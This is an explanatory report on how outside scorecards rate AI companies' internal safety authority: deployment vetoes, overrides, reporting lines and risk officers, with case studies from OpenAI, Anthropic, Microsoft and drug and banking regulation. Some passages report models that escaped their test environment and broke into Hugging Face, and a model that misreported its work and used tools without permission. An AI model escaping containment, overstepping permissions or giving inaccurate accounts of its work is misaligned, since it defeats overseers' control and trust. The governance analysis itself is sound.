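# Safety Team Authority as an Indicator in Ratings of AI Companies

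## What AI company scorecards measure, and where authority comes in

A scorecard of AI companies is a published comparison in which an outside body grades developers of advanced AI on a fixed set of indicators. Each indicator has a definition and a body of evidence behind it. One might cover whether the company lets independent experts test a model before release, and another whether its whistleblowing policy meets international standards. Nonprofits and individual researchers run the main scorecards, so a poor grade carries no legal penalty, but they hope companies will care about their standing anyway. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that public grades could start a race to the top among companies that want to be known as responsible. It adds that grading gives regulators practice in judgments the law may one day require of them,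 and helps members of the public, who cannot easily tell a serious safety policy from a showy one.

Raters consider, among other things, whether the people responsible for safety can stop a release, whom those people answer to, whether the board of directors oversees the decisions, and whether other managers can take away the safety budget. These criteria concern authority inside the company, which is different from team size because a company may employ many safety researchers and give them no say.

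Most of the public evidence on authority is in safety frameworks, the documents in which developers publish how they assess severe risks and what they will do about them. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. The risks are mainly help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control over an AI system. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 more than a dozen other companies promised to write similar documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that kept the promise and six that did not.

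A typical framework sets out levels of dangerous capability, the tests that would detect them, the safeguards the company would then need, and some way of ensuring that all this happens. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, covers the last part under "accountability" in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey that describes the frameworks without grading them. A reader would expect that part of a framework to identify who decides.

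### Who rates the companies, and from what evidence

The broadest current scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Institute has published four editions since November 2024. The latest, Summer 2026, came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral, and the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. It groups 37 indicators into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (how a company prepares for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

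The Institute's staff gather the evidence, and outside experts grade the companies. For the 2026 edition, the staff collected material up to June 3: technical documents on each model, research papers, company policies, executives' interviews and testimony, and press investigations into things the companies had not disclosed. They also emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions, nine of them about safety practices, frameworks and teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. The other four did not, and it was xAI's first failure to answer since the first edition.

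The staff then sort the evidence into grading sheets for a panel of seven reviewers, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Reviewers grade only the domains that fit their expertise. They give each company one letter grade per domain, with no fixed weights for the indicators inside it, so readers of the Index cannot tell how much a company's rules on stopping a release counted towards its grade. The Institute averages the reviewers' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

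A company that discloses little will tend to score badly under this method whatever it does in private, and the Institute concedes that it has trouble telling poor disclosure from poor practice. Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the Index does not suit its approach to developing models (NDTV ran the story as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*). Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify. Its objection is weak where authority is concerned, though it may be fair for some of the other indicators. A company cannot recall a model once strangers have copies of it, so who could have stopped the release matters at least as much for Mistral as for its rivals.

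SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has a narrower rating that covers only companies' safety frameworks. Its first ratings, introduced in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, gave grades out of five based on all of a company's public documents. By July 2025, when Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered a new round, SaferAI was using only the frameworks and scoring them on 65 criteria, each from 0 to 100%. Stelling and colleagues, who did the work at SaferAI, explain that a framework commits a company to a continuing practice, while a research paper may record something the company tried once and dropped. They add that large companies publish far more than small ones, which would bias a comparison based on all public documents.

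Their study applies the 65 weighted criteria to twelve frameworks under four headings: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the whole process. The criteria come from risk management in older industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. For each of the 780 pairings of company and criterion, the researchers give a score, the passage behind it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, which makes their judgments much easier to check than those of the Future of Life Institute's panel. However, they grade only what companies have written down, and a phrase like "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Companies also revise these documents. In February 2026, after the researchers had finished their assessment, Anthropic replaced the policy they had graded. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI last updated its public ratings in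 July 2026.

The Institute and SaferAI are not fully independent raters. The Institute took the four indicators in its safety-frameworks domain from SaferAI's scheme, and SaferAI shared its underlying evidence with the Institute, although the Institute's reviewers did their own scoring. When the two agree about who holds power inside a company, they may well have relied on the same passages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate findings would be. SaferAI also discloses that it helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that Stelling and colleagues then graded.

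The scorecards can still rank companies differently. SaferAI's study places Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Index places it behind, because Meta's framework contains firmer commitments on some points but Google DeepMind has a stronger record in research and testing. Neither ranking is a mistake, since SaferAI's study compares promises and the Index also takes conduct into account.

The 2024 rubric by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung is a scorecard design and contains no ratings of real companies. It has seven criteria and 21 indicators, with grades from A to F. The criteria fall into three groups, which cover whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders could find out. Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to use the rubric. Experts could fill in a survey, experts could grade, discuss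 and grade again, or auditors could go into the company with access to confidential papers and staff. The published scorecards most resemble the survey. Alaga and colleagues think the audit is the most useful method for judging whether staff have the power to carry out a framework, but it depends on the company's full cooperation.

AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, also scored companies in percentages across a wide range of safety practices. The site has not been updated since September 15, 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, so its scores don't reflect the frameworks that companies rewrote in 2026. The Institute still uses the site's list of technical safety research and adds newer papers to it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* mentions a separate risk-management assessment by UC Berkeley from April 2026.

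### Inputs, structure and results

A scorecard can measure a company's inputs, structure, and results. Inputs are the staff and money a company puts into safety, and the computing power it gives researchers for experiments on large models. Structure is who may make which decisions. Results are what the company released and how safely it did so.

The Index's current harms domain is almost entirely about results. Reviewers consider how models perform on safety benchmarks, how well safeguards hold, and the record of real incidents. Structure comes up mainly in two indicators. "Risk governance" covers clear ownership of risk, independent oversight, safety culture and disclosure. "Company structure and mandate" covers whether a company's legal structure contains enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit. Three more indicators cover whistleblowing protections, which are for employees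 who have found the ordinary channels closed and don't give them a vote on a release.

None of the 37 indicators is about the size, budget or computing power of a company's safety team. Reviewers raised the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly for having dedicated safety teams, and the Institute advises xAI to build a substantial one. Both consider whether a team exists, which is little evidence of the resources it has.

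Much of the Index does not fit neatly under any of these headings. For example, a company may test a model for dangerous abilities or publish research on controlling it. This work proves that somebody at the company had the means to do it, but not how many people were involved or whether any of them could have acted on a bad finding.

Non-monetary resourcing is what a safety team needs besides funding and staff positions: the right to decide or object, access to information and senior people, enough time to finish evaluations, and protection from interference. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung propose a similar criterion, "empowerment", which has two indicators. Under "access to resources", graders assess whether the people who carry out the framework have enough time, training, funding, information and what the rubric calls social and political capital. Under "autonomy", they assess whether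 those people are protected from colleagues with competing interests, such as the product team. The criterion therefore combines funding with non-monetary resources in one indicator and covers protection from interference in the other.

Raters look at structure partly because they can see it, although inputs seem to measure effort more directly. Companies put governance rules in their frameworks, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework. Companies are much less willing to publish staff numbers and budgets. The Institute says it built its indicators around what companies disclose, and it does not attempt to assess what they spend on protecting their models from theft.

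Visibility alone is a poor reason to grade structure, though, because raters would mostly be rewarding good drafting. Writing a paragraph on who may halt a launch costs a company far less than employing a hundred researchers, and Stelling and colleagues accept that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

The better reason is that a large team may still be ignored. Suppose one company has two hundred safety researchers who report their findings to a product manager, who can launch regardless. Another has twenty, and they can block a launch. Headcount would favour the first company ten to one, but it would not show what each company would do if a test went badly. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung likewise write that without enough autonomy, even well-resourced people and teams might fail to carry out their company's safety framework. Stelling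 and colleagues note that companies in other high-risk fields use independent risk officers and internal auditors partly to keep commercial pressure from overriding safety. The analogy offers some support, though it does not establish that the same roles would work as well in an AI company. It does explain why raters with a background in risk management look for them.

### Four indicators of authority

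Four features of a company's structure most directly affect how much power its safety staff have. Raters put these features under different headings and cover some in far more detail than others.

A deployment veto is the power of a person or body to stop a model's release without the agreement of those who want to release it. An override is the power of a higher person or body to set aside a safety recommendation or refusal. If the chief executive can readily reverse a refusal, it is in effect only advice. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 recommendations to OpenAI include ending the leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that advises on such decisions. The Institute also complains that outsiders cannot tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

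The reporting line determines who appoints, pays, assesses and can dismiss the head of safety, and who hears from that person directly. A head of safety whose bonus depends on the manager of the product under review has an obvious reason to go along with a launch. Raters address this mostly through the executive risk officer, a senior manager whose main duty is risk and who has the standing to challenge other executives. SaferAI has a criterion for this post, and the Institute recommends that Google DeepMind create one.

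A board safety committee is a group of directors who oversee safety decisions. Some committees can reverse a decision and others can only ask about it, and the name doesn't show which. SaferAI scores board-level oversight as a separate topic within risk governance. In the Index, it comes up in the reviewers' remarks, such as the criticism that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions.

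A protected budget is money, staff posts or computing power reserved for safety work that other managers cannot redirect on their own. The amount is an input, while the protection is part of the company's structure because it is a rule about who may decide. A company could firmly protect a very small budget, or spend heavily on safety but let the product team take the computing power in the week before a launch. None of the Index's 37 indicators covers protected budgets. The empowerment criterion in the 2024 rubric comes closest to defining one, if a grader reads its two indicators together, which are that the team has the resources and that people with competing interests cannot interfere.

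As companies write them down, all four describe formal authority, the right to decide. Real authority is effective control over the decision, and it depends on information as well as rights. A committee with the right to block any release has little real authority if it first hears of a model the evening before launch.

It is still unclear whether a safety team's authority can substitute for staff and money or complements them, making each worth more when the other is present. The answer affects how much a good governance grade should reassure someone who doesn't know the team's size.

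## Deployment veto: who can stop a release

Under their safety frameworks, one company has a group that makes recommendations about releases, another has an officer who approves them, and a third has a board that oversees them. Only some of these roles include a deployment veto, and four weaker powers are easy to mistake for a veto.

The weakest form of authority over a release is advice. An adviser can tell executives not to release a model, but the executives can release it anyway. They may hesitate if they would have to explain publicly why they ignored the advice.

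A required signature comes closer to a veto. If a release needs the head of safety's signature, the head of safety can block it by refusing to sign, provided nobody else can sign instead. This power is weaker if a refusal only sends the dispute to the chief executive, or if the signature certifies something narrow, such as that the team has finished the planned tests.

Some safety staff can delay a release but not prevent it. They may require another round of tests or stronger safeguards before launch. A delay can turn into a refusal if the conditions are hard to meet, but it achieves little if executives can set its end date.

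Other people can reverse a release decision once the model is out. This is useful when the company runs the model on its own servers. The Future of Life Institute's company survey covers whether a developer could return to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. Reversal does not prevent harm in the meantime, and it does not work for freely downloadable models like Mistral's.

Job titles don't reveal which of these powers a person has. It helps to ask who may override the person, on what grounds, and what happens if the person says nothing. A refusal has some force if the chief executive must show that a specific condition is met before overriding it. The grounds on which safety staff may refuse a release also matter. If they may refuse only when a model fails a particular test, they can't block a release over a danger that nobody thought to test for.

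It is easy to overlook what happens when the safety team says nothing. An overworked team will let models through if it has to object by a deadline to stop a launch, but will delay them if the launch needs its approval. OpenAI chose the more cautious default for one purpose in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). When monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule applies to the training, testing and use of models inside the company, but a company could write a release rule in the same way.

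### Who decides at each company

The Future of Life Institute recorded the companies' decision rules in the grading sheets for its Summer 2026 Index. None of the recorded rules clearly gives a company's safety staff a veto.

| Company | Who decides on a release | What safety staff can do | Who can set their view aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The CEO makes the ultimate determination | The Responsible Scaling Officer approves | Apparently the CEO |
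| OpenAI | Leadership | The Safety Advisory Group recommends | Leadership |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "governance function" | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer | The Director of Alignment and Risk can ask for tests and safeguards | The Chief AI Officer |
| xAI | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | No published framework | No published framework | No published framework |

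Anthropic comes closest to having a veto. Under version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated April 29, 2026, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) carries out the policy and approves decisions to develop or deploy a model. The CEO makes the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that follow from it. The officer can block a release if it needs both approvals. The Institute suggests that it does when it describes the normal approval of a risk report as coming from "just the CEO and RSO". But "ultimate" suggests that the CEO would prevail if the two disagreed. Because the rule as the Institute reports it is unclear on this point, an outsider should probably assume that the CEO can override the officer.

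Anthropic also has a special rule for when it wants to go ahead mainly because its model adds little to the risk that competitors already pose, an argument known as marginal risk. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, must then both approve the risk report. In ordinary cases, they learn of the decision after the CEO and the officer have made it, and the Institute finds it unclear whether they could veto it at that point.

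At OpenAI, the safety group's role in releases is advisory. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It may recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and recommend stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject any of these recommendations, and a board committee can reverse leadership's decision. The group has the final say on some smaller questions, such as whether a doubtful case falls under the framework.

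The framework also includes stops that apply even if nobody objects. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the more dangerous "Critical" level, it promises to halt further development until it has specified suitable safeguards. These promises have some value because they put the burden on whoever wants to go ahead, but leadership still makes the final judgment about whether the safeguards are sufficient.

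OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a rival only if it has rigorously confirmed that the rival has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must also conclude that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, publicly admit the change, and stay more protective than the rival. The framework's main text sets no such conditions on leadership's general right to reject the group's advice.

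Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, allows an external deployment only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. This is the right default, because a release cannot go ahead without approval, but nobody outside the company can tell who must give that approval. Version 2.0 gave examples of the bodies that might approve a response to a dangerous capability: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It joined them with "and/or", so a reader could not tell whether one approval was enough or what would happen if two councils disagreed.

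Meta is much clearer about who decides. Under the framework it published in April 2026, the Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the risk assessment, working under the supervision of the Chief AI Officer. Either of them can then ask for more tests or require more safeguards, but deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. The director could therefore delay a release, but only for as long as the Chief AI Officer allowed it.

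xAI's framework, from August 2025, ties deployment to scores on safety benchmarks but does not define who reads the scores and decides. xAI also reserves the argument that a model's benefits may outweigh the risk a benchmark has identified, and the Institute infers that a bad result may not lead to a pause. The company says it may temporarily shut down a system where warranted, which is a power of reversal.

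Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have no published frameworks. The three Chinese developers have signed a pledge to designate a leader responsible for AI safety and security, and Mistral has signed one to assign roles and responsibilities. A company could keep either pledge without giving anyone it appoints the power to stop a release.

The law does not settle who can stop a release. California's SB 53 and similar legislation in New York and Illinois require large developers to describe how they review risks and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to base "go/no-go" decisions on whether the risks are acceptable. As the Institute summarises them, these provisions require a company to have a decision process but let it give the final decision to the executive who most wants the launch.

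### The unfinished rewrite at OpenAI

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company's models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated back to 2023. A rewrite could have changed who makes the final decision on a release, but OpenAI does not seem to have published one, and the April 2025 version still appears to be in force.

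OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. It does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it announced the new document. Under the new framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, while a model with acceptable risk "may be approved". The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations help justify OpenAI's conclusion about the risk, so the group's role is still advisory.

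Later publications are consistent with this. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, applies the Preparedness Framework's thresholds to the company's new model. At the end of that month, OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify" its safeguards for training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, describes a safety review that a model must pass to advance to the next stage. OpenAI adds that it may review the resulting decisions with the Safety Advisory Group, which is weaker than requiring the group's consent.

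OpenAI changed its practice during training faster than its written rules. In July, two of its models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused some training and stopped research work that did not meet tougher security standards. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that however long it takes to meet the standards, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads". This is a power to delay, and its default is cautious because work stays stopped until it meets the standards.

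The breach also shows that a deployment veto beginning at public release would miss earlier dangers. The models did their damage during testing, before anyone had asked whether to release them. The Future of Life Institute likewise advises OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before doing so widely.

OpenAI had promised to halt development at the Critical level. On September 1, it placed Astra at that level for cybersecurity, the first time it had done so with any model, and described the stronger safeguards Astra would need. It unveiled the model the same month. OpenAI may well have judged the safeguards correctly, but it set the conditions for going ahead and decided when it had met them, and the Preparedness Framework gives nobody on the safety side the authority to overrule that decision.

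### An approval that Microsoft skipped

Before OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group, it shared a review body, the Deployment Safety Board, with Microsoft, its largest investor. The board had members from both companies and was supposed to review powerful new models for serious risks before either company released them. On paper, its approval was required, so a release should not have gone ahead if the board had not responded.

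In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India without the safety board's approval. The test became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to the New York Times. Microsoft initially denied that the test used an OpenAI model. It later confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. Kokotajlo also said that the board did nothing to stop a wider launch after learning of the test.

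Nobody asked the Deployment Safety Board for approval in this case, so nobody had to override it. Only an agreement between the companies required that approval, and Microsoft evidently had what it needed to run the model without it. A veto needs a practical barrier behind it, such as a release system that prevents engineers from putting a model in front of users until the reviewers have entered their approval. The case also raises the question of what counts as a release, because a company that exempts small trials from review can expose real people to a model and still claim that it has not deployed it.

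OpenAI's directors had trouble learning what the safety board had approved. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. By Hagey's account, the independent directors learned of the Indian test, in which Microsoft had bypassed the safety board, from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting. They could hardly have defended the safety board's authority without knowing about the test.

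### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI had a formal process of its own by the time it launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. It had adopted the first version of the Preparedness Framework in December 2023. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, records that this version set up both the Safety Advisory Group and a team to carry out the assessments.

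That July, The Washington Post reported that the team had squeezed its tests into about a week to meet the launch date, and that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The Wall Street Journal later reported that safety staff had worked 20-hour days without time to check their results, and that an analysis after the launch had found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion. In its official assessment, published in August, OpenAI rated persuasion as a medium risk, a level at which its rules allowed release.

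The disputed rating makes it hard to say whether a slower process would have stopped GPT-4o. But the case shows how executives can get the launch they want without overriding anyone. The people responsible for the tests gave a favourable answer based on the evidence they could collect in the time they had. With a full veto, they would still have had the same launch date and the same limited evidence, and refusing would have meant stopping a major product on a suspicion. A veto protects against a rushed launch only if its holder can also refuse because the testing is unfinished.

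### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra can look like a safety veto. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026, but announced on September 28 that it would not. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* noted that the announcement came one day before OpenAI's developer conference, where it has presented new products in the past.

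*Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, a Greek article from Reporter.gr based on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, gives the fullest account of why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than earlier models at long tasks without human help, but less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It started tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools even where that might have been unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting on its work.

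None of these reports names the person or body that made the decision. They attribute it to OpenAI. Jain's public explanation is only weak evidence that the safety staff's findings were decisive, because anyone in her post would probably have given one whether she had blocked the release, advised against it or simply supplied the test results. It is also unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group handled the case. The Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The faults Jain described could be serious without reaching that level.

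A veto matters when its holder disagrees with the people who want to release a model. Nobody has reported a disagreement over GPT-6.1 Astra. Executives also had their own reasons to hold it back: OpenAI was under scrutiny for the Hugging Face breach, Altman had endorsed slower development, and the company had just launched GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models. Giving up another release was a real but manageable loss for OpenAI.

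OpenAI's executives probably chose not to release the model, on the advice or evidence of their safety staff, as the published rules provide. The decision therefore counts in OpenAI's favour and is some evidence that the leadership listens, but it is poor evidence that the safety staff could have stopped the release against the leadership's wishes. Minutes showing that safety staff refused a release that executives wanted would be much better evidence.

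A reorganisation two months earlier fits this reading. In July, OpenAI moved its safety department under Glaese, and chief research officer Mark Chen said the merger would give safety engineering a much earlier say in launch decisions, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. An earlier say could spare the staff another week like the one before GPT-4o, but it would not give them the final decision on a release.

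### The drug manufacturer's quality unit

American drug makers must give an internal unit the power to reject finished products, which no AI company has clearly done. Under a federal regulation, 21 CFR 211.22, every manufacturer must have a quality control unit with "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drug products. The unit also approves or rejects the procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality, and can examine production records for errors. It must have adequate laboratory facilities for testing, and the company must put the unit's responsibilities in writing.

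The regulation guards against overrides much more strongly than anything in the AI companies' frameworks. It provides no procedure for a sales director or chief executive to approve a batch that the unit has rejected. The law treats a drug as adulterated if the company breaks the manufacturing rules, even if nothing turns out to be wrong with the pills, and selling adulterated drugs is a crime. The unit bases its rejections mostly on written specifications, such as a tablet's strength or purity. The company also can't treat the unit's silence as approval, because another rule, 21 CFR 211.192, requires the unit to review and approve the production records before the company releases a batch.

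The arrangement has lasted for decades in a profitable industry, so a veto inside a company is at least workable. It also illustrates that a veto needs more than the right to refuse. The regulation also gives the unit access to records and laboratories, and a government inspector can later check whether the company respected the unit's decisions. Advice from the Safety Advisory Group has no comparable protection.

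The comparison has limits. A quality unit checks whether a batch matches a specification, after the government has separately decided that the drug may be sold. An AI safety team has to judge a new product against thresholds that its own company wrote and may revise. A drug manufacturer also makes many batches and can afford to destroy one, while an AI company may have spent a fortune on the only flagship model it has ready. Someone who refuses to approve that model would therefore face far more pressure than someone who rejects a batch, and would have much less to cite in defence of the refusal.

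The closest equivalent would therefore be a narrow veto, which would let a safety officer refuse a release if the company had not finished its tests, the tested model differed from the one it planned to ship, or a required safeguard was missing. Each of these can be checked against records, as a tablet's strength can. These grounds would have covered the Indian test, and probably the rush before GPT-4o if the framework had fixed the amount of testing in advance. They would not cover a model that passed every test but still worried the testers.

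### The case against a safety veto

Giving safety staff a veto has drawbacks, and a company could reasonably decide against it. One drawback is that it may blur accountability. At present, if Meta releases a dangerous model, the Chief AI Officer will have approved it. If the head of safety also had to approve releases, each could blame the other after an accident. The Chief AI Officer could claim to have relied on the safety review, and the head of safety could claim to have reviewed only what the Chief AI Officer's staff supplied.

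This worry is a good reason to write the rule carefully. A second signature doesn't have to weaken the first if the company states what each person certifies. The executive would answer for the decision to release, and the safety head for the finding that the release met the safety conditions. Among the current rules, Google DeepMind's obscures responsibility the most, and it gives no identifiable person a veto.

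Excess caution is a harder problem. Someone with a veto will take much of the blame if a model causes a disaster but get little credit for the useful things a released model does, so they may refuse too often or keep asking for one more test. A model that can find flaws in software may help criminals, for instance, but it may also help the people who repair those flaws, and a refusal prevents both. Competitors may release something similar a month later, in which case the refusal costs the company money and makes nobody safer.

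Executives have incentives to release, and a veto can correct for them. But a safety team biased toward blocking and executives biased toward releasing may reach a stalemate instead of a balanced decision. Limiting the grounds for a veto and setting deadlines helps, provided that a missed deadline sends the case to the board and does not count as approval. The argument about competitors is best handled openly, as Anthropic does by requiring the board and the trustees to approve any release that relies on it.

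A veto could also lead executives to stop thinking about risk. Banks often try to make the unit that takes a risk responsible for it, and have a separate risk department challenge that unit's decisions. If the people building models know that someone else will catch the dangerous ones, they may push every model as far as they can and leave safety to the other department. However, a veto only blocks releases, so an executive still has to approve them, and the company can require the executive to sign and give written reasons before the safety officer sees the case. That should reduce the problem, but it won't remove it if executives come to treat their signature as a formality.

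These objections apply more strongly to a broad veto than to a narrow one. They also allow a compromise in which the chief executive may override a refusal, but only personally, in writing, and after informing the board. The decision would stay with the person who answers for the company, and these requirements would deter casual overrides. Anthropic already sends its board and trustees the decision on a risk report, along with internal feedback, but only after the approval. Sending them before the release would give the directors a chance to act on what they read.

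Under any of these rules, a chief executive who cannot overrule the head of safety may still be able to replace them.

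## Reporting lines and the executive risk officer

Managers can influence a head of safety most directly by replacing them, but they also choose who gets the job, set pay, write the annual appraisal and control which concerns reach the board. All of these powers belong to the reporting line. An organisation chart shows each person reporting to one boss, but several people can share these powers. For instance, a chief executive might write the appraisal, while a dismissal needs the board's consent.

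Who appoints the risk officer matters because a manager who picks an agreeable person will rarely need to pressure them later. An interim officer is easier to pressure, since they may want the permanent post and know who will make that appointment. A manager can also use an appraisal to punish an officer for objecting to a release, by marking them down as hard to work with and not mentioning the objection.

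A safety head's pay is difficult to separate from product launches. A board can make sure the bonus does not depend on sales or release dates, but senior staff at AI companies often hold much of their wealth in company shares, so a successful launch may make the safety head richer regardless of who sets the salary.

A dispute at the British bank HBOS illustrates why it matters who can dismiss a risk officer. Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk, lost his job in 2004. In 2009, a year after the bank nearly collapsed, he told a parliamentary committee that he had warned HBOS it was growing too fast, and that the chief executive had dismissed him and replaced him with a sales manager who had no background in risk. HBOS disputed this, and a review it had commissioned from the accountants KPMG did not support Moore's claims. A rule requiring the board to approve the dismissal and publish its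 reasons would have made it harder to remove him quietly, though it would not have settled who was right.

The head of safety's direct access to the board is useful even when nobody threatens them. OpenAI's independent directors learned of the unapproved GPT-4 test in India from an employee in a hallway. A regular private meeting with the head of safety would have been a more reliable way to find out.

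### Who the head of safety answers to

A head of safety who reports to the chief of product or research works close to the people building the models and hears about their plans early. But the manager wants the product to ship. A research chief also has this conflict, though it may be less obvious because researchers don't have sales targets. Research chiefs usually succeed by producing a more capable model, and a safety finding can delay that.

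Reporting to the chief executive puts the safety team on the same level as product and research, so neither department can suppress its complaints. This helps less when the chief executive is pushing for a launch.

A head of safety who reports only to the board has the most protection from executives but may know the least about what they are doing. Directors meet a few times a year and cannot supervise daily work. Engineers may also treat the safety head as an inspector and share plans only when they have to.

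Some companies therefore use two reporting lines. US regulations require the chief risk officer of a large bank to report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The chief executive can manage the daily work while the committee hears about problems first-hand. The committee also needs some say over the officer's pay and dismissal. If the chief executive alone decides these, the officer can still brief the committee but will hesitate to contradict the chief executive in front of it.

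### What would count as an executive risk officer

Raters look for an executive risk officer partly because one person can be held accountable for risk more clearly than several committees can. The officer's rank also matters because an executive can raise a concern in the meeting where the company decides, instead of emailing it to the head of product as a junior safety manager might.

The most detailed public description of such a post comes from banking. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and regulators agree on common standards, published its *Corporate governance principles for banks* in 2015. The committee expects banks to have an independent risk function under a chief risk officer with "sufficient stature, independence, resources and access to the board".

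The Committee says the officer should be senior enough to challenge other executives and should have access to any information the job requires. The officer should have no responsibility for a business that earns revenue, and should not hold a second senior job, a practice the Committee calls "dual hatting". The Committee also says the officer should report to the board or its risk committee and be able to meet the directors without other executives present.

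The Basel standard also covers most of the ways chief executives could punish a risk officer they find inconvenient. The board or its risk committee should approve the officer's appointment and dismissal and review the officer's performance, pay and budget. If the bank removes the officer, it should disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. Banks adapt the principles to their size, and the standard binds them only as far as national regulators apply it.

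Job titles are a poor guide to whether someone meets this standard. A "chief safety officer" who also ran model training would fail, while a head of risk whom only the board could dismiss might pass. Raters of AI companies have so far been less demanding. Stelling and colleagues check each safety framework for a dedicated executive risk officer, and most companies score zero because their frameworks describe nobody in the role. G42, Cohere and Microsoft mention a related role but give little detail.

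The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also expects signatories to designate at least one member of their management body to support and monitor the management of severe risks, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute. Signatories are also expected to have someone in a separate assurance role, such as a head of internal audit, tell the board whether the company's risk processes are adequate. The summary does not mention a ban on combining the management role with another job, so a company could apparently give it to its head of research.

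### The posts at each company

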